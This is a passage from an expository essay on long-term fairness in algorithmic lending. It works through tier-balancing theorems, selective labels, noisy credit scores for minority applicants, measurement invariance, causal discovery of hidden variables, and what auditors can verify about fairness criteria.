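| Accepted | 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| Refused | 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |

Tang and colleagues treat a person's ability to repay as a characteristic that affects her future whether or not anyone observes it. Oddly, this means that if she is refused a loan she would have repaid, her tier still rises. They took the multiplicative form from models of evolution, not from data on borrowers.

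### What decisions can do to the gap in tiers

Their first theorem is that one round of decisions can't generally balance the tiers. Each person's tier is multiplied by one of four numbers, so two unequal tiers become equal only if the ratio between them equals the ratio between two of those numbers. The other exceptions occur because tiers are capped at 1. In the example above, if everyone would repay and everyone's tier is already above 0.91, everyone reaches 1 even if the bank lends to only one group.

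The second theorem concerns a perfect predictor, which accepts exactly the people who would repay. It satisfies equalised odds but widens the gap. With the same α's, a person's tier is multiplied by 1.3 if they would repay and by 0.7 if they would not. Suppose everyone in group A has a tier of 0.6 and everyone in group B a tier of 0.3. Group A's average rises to 0.636 and group B's falls to 0.264, so the gap grows from 30 points to 37. The gap also grew in 20-round simulations with perfect prediction.

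The proof assumes that tiers are spread in a particular way over the whole range from 0 to 1. Without that assumption, the result can reverse. If the two groups start at 0.3 and 0.1, they fall to 0.264 and 0.076, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 19 because both groups are moving towards zero.

The third theorem covers counterfactually fair predictors, which would make the same decision about a person if that person had belonged to the other group and had therefore had a different income, education and so on. Such a predictor can narrow the gap if repayment has no effect on the next tier (α_Y = 0), R is below 27/8, and the effect of the decision, α_D, is greater than ∛R − 1, where R is the number of acceptances for every refusal among people whose repayment would depend on their group. With two acceptances for every refusal, a loan has to raise a person's tier by more than 26%, and a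 refusal has to lower it by as much.

The arithmetic behind the theorem makes it less encouraging. If a person's tier is 0.6 but would have been 0.3 in the other group, and α_D is 0.3, a refusal changes the two tiers to 0.42 and 0.21, narrowing the difference from 30 points to 21. An acceptance changes them to 0.78 and 0.39, widening it to 39. If one such person is refused and another accepted, the average difference stays at 30. The gap therefore narrows only if refusals outnumber acceptances or if accepted people reach the maximum tier, and in the first case it narrows because refusals make people worse off.

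Tang and colleagues also simulated 20 rounds starting from the FICO data, with a counterfactually fair predictor that the bank retrained in each round. The gap shrank at first, then began to grow around the twelfth round. A bank that reviewed its policy after ten rounds would have concluded that it was working. The simulated bank didn't have to measure the tiers, because the researchers used the credit scores as the initial tiers and calculated every later tier from the update rule.

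### Records that exist only for accepted people

In this model a group's average tier equals the share of its members who would repay, so a bank that lent to everybody could estimate the average from its own records. Real banks can't, because they have no repayment records for the people they refuse, a problem known as selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a gap of zero among accepted people doesn't imply a gap of zero in the population.

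| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 50 | 20 |
| Accepted and qualified | 45 | 18 |
| Qualified share of those accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Refused but qualified | 15 | 12 |
| Qualified share of the whole group | 60% | 30% |

The bank's records contain only the first three rows, so group A's qualification rate could be anything from 45% to 95% and group B's anything from 18% to 98%. The bank therefore can't tell which group's rate is higher. An algorithm can minimise the gap among accepted people just by changing whom it accepts.

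Equal opportunity is even harder to check this way. The bank in the table accepts 75% of the qualified people in group A and 60% of those in group B. If it looks only at people it accepted, it will find that it accepted 100% of the qualified people in both groups, whatever its policy.

Valdrighi and colleagues' correction is to predict the missing outcomes and then allow for the errors in the predictions. For the qualification gap,

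estimated gap = true gap + (r_A × e_A − r_B × e_B),

where r is the share of a group that the bank refuses and e is the average error of its predictions for those people. Suppose the bank predicts that 20% of the refused people in group A would repay, when the truth is 30%, and that 25% of those in group B would, when the truth is 15%. The estimated gap is then 30 − 5 − 8, or 17 points. An equal error in both groups also distorts the result, because it counts for more in the group that the bank refuses more often. To guarantee a true gap of at most 5 points, Valdrighi and colleagues require both the estimated gap and the error term to be at most 2.5.

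The bank can't observe the errors for refused people either, so it has to infer them from people it accepted, giving more weight to those who resemble the refused. If applicants with middling scores make up 30% of the refused but only 10% of everyone the bank has accepted, each accepted applicant with a middling score counts three times.

This works only if everyone the bank might refuse had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. A bank that has never lent to anyone with a score below 500 has no borrowers in that range to reweight. The decision must also depend only on recorded features. If loan officers used their impressions of applicants, the people they accepted would be better risks than the people they refused with the same score. Finally, the chance of repayment at each score must stay the same over time.

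Valdrighi and colleagues built an algorithm on these results and tested it in three simulations that started from real data. The lending simulation used the FICO file, the bail simulation used the COMPAS records, and the simulation of admission to an exam-preparation course used records from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The table gives the average gap in percentage points. "Accuracy" means that decisions should be correct equally often in both groups.

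| Simulation and condition | No fairness condition | Fairness judged on accepted people | Fairness judged on everyone's true outcome | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, equal opportunity | 38 | 37 | 5 | 3 |
| Bail, accuracy | 9 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Course admission, equal qualification | 15 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Lending, equal qualification | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Bail, equal qualification | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

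In the first row, the correction works almost perfectly. The algorithm that measured fairness on accepted people performed like one with no fairness condition, while the corrected algorithm did slightly better than one with access to every true outcome. But the correction reduced the lender's gain from 625 units to 246. The results held when Valdrighi and colleagues mildly violated the first assumption by having the lender always refuse the applicants it was least inclined to accept.

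The last three rows matter more for a supporter of equal qualification. In lending, the gap stayed at 42 points even when the algorithm was given data on who would repay. Nearly half of the black borrowers start in the two lowest of ten score bands, where more than half of borrowers default, and a default moves them down a band. Lending to them would make matters worse, and refusing them would change nothing. Under this response rule, knowing the hidden variable doesn't help a lender that can only accept or refuse.

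### Less information about one group

Economists have found ways to learn about refused applicants without lending to them at random. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, combined credit records for 50 million Americans with mortgage data. They looked at how well people who were refused a mortgage repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among approved applicants, repayment of those other debts predicted mortgage default well. Blattner and Nelson also used the timing of regulators' examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve their whole local community. Banks approve more applicants just before an examination, and the repayment records of these additional borrowers show how people near the cut-off would have repaid.

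Neither method covers everyone, and the people they miss are often those a bank knows least about. Someone without any loan has no other debt to check, and the extra borrowers approved before an examination reveal little about applicants far below the cut-off.

Blattner and Nelson found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants, by a standard measure of predictive power. In their model of a lender, the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as for other applicants. Better software barely helped, even when they fitted a separate model to each group. About half of the difference arose because these groups' credit records showed fewer loans, shorter histories and more past defaults. They estimate that equally precise scores would cut the disparity in approval rates by up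 to half.

Refusals perpetuate the problem, since a person who can't borrow builds no credit record, and the next lender knows little about her. Because lending affects how much is known about borrowers, a change in the gap between groups is also hard to interpret. If a bank starts lending to more people in group B, their credit records grow and their scores become more accurate. The measured gap may then shift even if nobody's ability to repay has changed.

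Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that an applicant shouldn't suffer because the lender is uncertain about her. One of their rules accepts a person if

estimated chance of repayment + margin of error > cut-off.

With a cut-off of 86%, the lender refuses an applicant at 82% with a margin of 2 points but accepts one with the same score and a margin of 8. The rule doesn't refer to groups, but it helps a group with thin records more often. The lender also learns from each such loan, so the margins shrink over time.

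They tested related methods on simulated loan applications over ten quarters. Three methods that gave some uncertain applicants a loan performed similarly. A fourth, which tried to count the gains and losses from refusals as well as from loans, had smaller differences between groups and earned as much when the recorded outcomes were biased. The reason is unclear because the paper's definition of utility counts refusing a good borrower as a loss, but its training formula counts it as a gain.

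Lending at random to some of the applicants a lender is unsure about again raises the objection that like cases should be treated alike. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this practice may break anti-discrimination law in some jurisdictions and that customers may not accept it. They also restrict it to applicants between a clear yes and a clear no, so the lender learns nothing about those it clearly refuses.

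Measuring the whole gap would cost more. If the bank in the table above lent to 400 randomly chosen people in each group whom it would otherwise refuse, about 620 of the 800 would default. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, the bank would lose the profit from about 3,500 repaid loans, and 620 people would have a default on their record. The bank would then know the qualification gap to within about 4 points either way. Under feedback control, the gap shrinks by about an eighth in a round, from 30 points to 26. A second experiment of the same size couldn't reliably distinguish that change from chance.

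### Equal scores and equal qualification

Even complete records would show only whether people repaid, not whether repayment, or a score, reflects the same underlying quality in both groups. Psychologists have studied that second question since the 1960s, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought their approach to machine learning. The paper distinguishes a construct, such as socio-economic status, from the procedure that measures it, such as recording income. A procedure's errors may differ between groups. On dating websites, for example, both sexes exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so a researcher who relied on the profiles would overestimate the height difference between men and women.

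A measured outcome can also change when the underlying behaviour does not. The developers of the COMPAS score defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If police patrol one neighbourhood less, its measured reoffending rate will fall even if its residents commit as many crimes as before. An institution that tracked progress by arrests would then report a narrowing gap.

Test designers check for bias one question at a time. Under the usual definition, which dates from 1979 according to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), a question is unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. Applying this definition requires knowing people's ability, and the best available measure is often the test that contains the question. Designers can therefore spot a question that is unusually hard for one group, but not bias that makes every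 question harder for that group by the same amount.

Suppose group A averages 60 marks and group B averages 50. Group B may know less, or the test may give its members 10 fewer marks than equally knowledgeable members of group A. The averages are the same in both cases, so they can't show which is true. Psychologists usually rely on "anchor" questions, which they assume work identically in both groups. If the groups do equally well on the anchors, the 10-mark difference comes from the other questions. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) explains that this assumption allows researchers to estimate each group's distribution of ability. Researchers still have to justify their choice of anchors on grounds other than the data.

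Actual repayment is the natural check on a credit score. In the FICO data, Valdrighi and colleagues found that black borrowers were slightly less likely to repay than white borrowers in the same score band. Equal scores therefore don't mean equal qualification in these data, and closing the gap in scores would leave a gap in repayment. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, accepts prediction of default as one test of a creditworthiness measure but cautions that validity involves more than predictive accuracy. The interest rate affects who defaults, so a score could predict default perfectly without showing that a group charged higher rates was less reliable.

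A test that measures fairly can also violate a present-period condition. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) showed that a test which works identically in two groups generally can't satisfy equalised odds if one group has higher ability on average. As with Corbett-Davies and Goel's accurate lender, a larger share of the qualified people in the group with lower average ability are close to the cutoff, so the test fails a larger share of them. *Measurement invariance, selection invariance, and fair selection revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2023) later corrected and generalised the 2008 results.

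In Raab and Liu's model, a person is either qualified or not, and all qualified people have the same spread of scores. If ability instead comes in degrees, a bank that finds unequal pass rates among qualified people can't conclude that its score is biased, and equal pass rates wouldn't show that the score is fair.

### What causal discovery can recover

Tang and colleagues argue that defining fairness in terms of hidden variables isn't "an unrealistic fantasy". They point to causal discovery, a field that infers causal structure from data, and cite four papers from 2020 to 2022 that identify structures with hidden variables under certain assumptions. Three of these papers assume that the variables depend on one another linearly, and mostly need random influences that don't follow a bell curve. The fourth, by Bohdan Kivva and colleagues, treats the data as a mixture of subpopulations that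 the hidden variables create. Generally, each hidden variable must also affect several observed ones in sufficiently distinct ways.

A simple case shows why several are necessary. Suppose a hidden tier affects income, savings and rent payments, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and nothing else connects the three. With everything on a standard scale, the correlation between two of them is the product of their strengths. If income and savings correlate at 0.48, income and rent at 0.40, and savings and rent at 0.30, then

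(strength for income)² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64.

The strengths are therefore 0.8 for income, 0.6 for savings and 0.5 for rent, even though nobody has observed the tier. With only income and savings, we would know that their strengths multiply to 0.48, but not what each strength is.

But correlations like these can't show whether one group's tiers are lower than the other's. If group B has lower income, savings and rent payments, its members may have lower tiers, or employers and landlords may treat them worse at the same tier. The correlations within each group can be identical in the two cases. Telling them apart requires an anchor, meaning at least one observed variable that depends on tier in the same way in both groups. Tang and colleagues' model assumes that repayment is such an anchor, since a given tier means the same chance of repayment in either group.

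Even with that assumption, one repayment record per person reveals only a group's average. Half of a group repays whether everyone has a tier of 0.5 or equal numbers have tiers near 1 and near 0. Tier balancing treats these groups as very different, but telling them apart would require several loans to each person. Tang and colleagues didn't try to infer tiers from data. They say causal discovery would be welcome but isn't necessary for their analysis, and acknowledge that they consider only one hidden cause.

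### Whether present-period conditions are easier to check

Qualification is hard to measure, but that counts against equal qualification as a goal only if the alternatives don't require measuring it. Two of the best-known present-period conditions do require it, though some other alternatives don't.

| Requirement | What someone checking it has to know |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The decisions and each person's group |
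| One cut-off for everybody | The rule |
| One limit on risk for everybody | How people near the cut-off would repay, in each group |
| Equal opportunity | How many refused people were qualified, in each group |
| Equalised odds | The same |
| Equal qualification | The same, in every round, with a measure that keeps its meaning across groups and over time |

Demographic parity is the easiest fairness criterion to check because it doesn't depend on anyone's true outcome, which is also why Valdrighi and colleagues leave it out of their study. An auditor can check it on the day of the decisions but needs to know each person's group, which the Federal Reserve Board had to estimate for some of the people in the credit-score data.

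Anyone who can inspect the rule can partly check whether it sets a single limit on risk, because they can see whether it has one cut-off. It is harder to establish whether that cut-off represents the same risk in both groups, but this depends mainly on people near the cut-off, and methods like Blattner and Nelson's provide some evidence about them. A procedural rule therefore has a practical advantage over equal qualification, which also depends on people far below the cut-off.

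Even in a single round, equalised odds and equal opportunity can't be checked without knowing who is qualified. In the example with 50 and 20 acceptances, the bank can't check either condition without knowing that it refused 15 qualified people in group A and 12 in group B. A bank with that information also knows the qualification gap. A supporter of equalised odds therefore can't object to equal qualification on the ground that nobody can see who is qualified. However, equal qualification also requires comparable measurements over many rounds and a forecast of how people will respond.

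Tang and colleagues offer some support for using demographic parity, which is easy to check, as a stand-in for equal qualification. Their Proposition B.1 holds that once tiers are balanced, demographic parity keeps them balanced. However, their proof treats equal acceptance rates as if they meant that nobody's decision depended on group, which is a stronger condition.

Suppose tiers are balanced across two groups, with half of each group at 0.8 and half at 0.4. A bank accepts the people at 0.8 from group A and the people at 0.4 from group B, the kind of careless selection that Hardt and colleagues warned about. Both acceptance rates are 50%. If acceptance raises a person's tier by 10% of its current value, refusal lowers it by 10% and repayment has no effect, the average tier goes from 0.60 to 0.62 in group A and from 0.60 to 0.58 in group B. An auditor who looked only at acceptance rates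 would see no problem. To notice the growing gap, the auditor would need to know who could repay.
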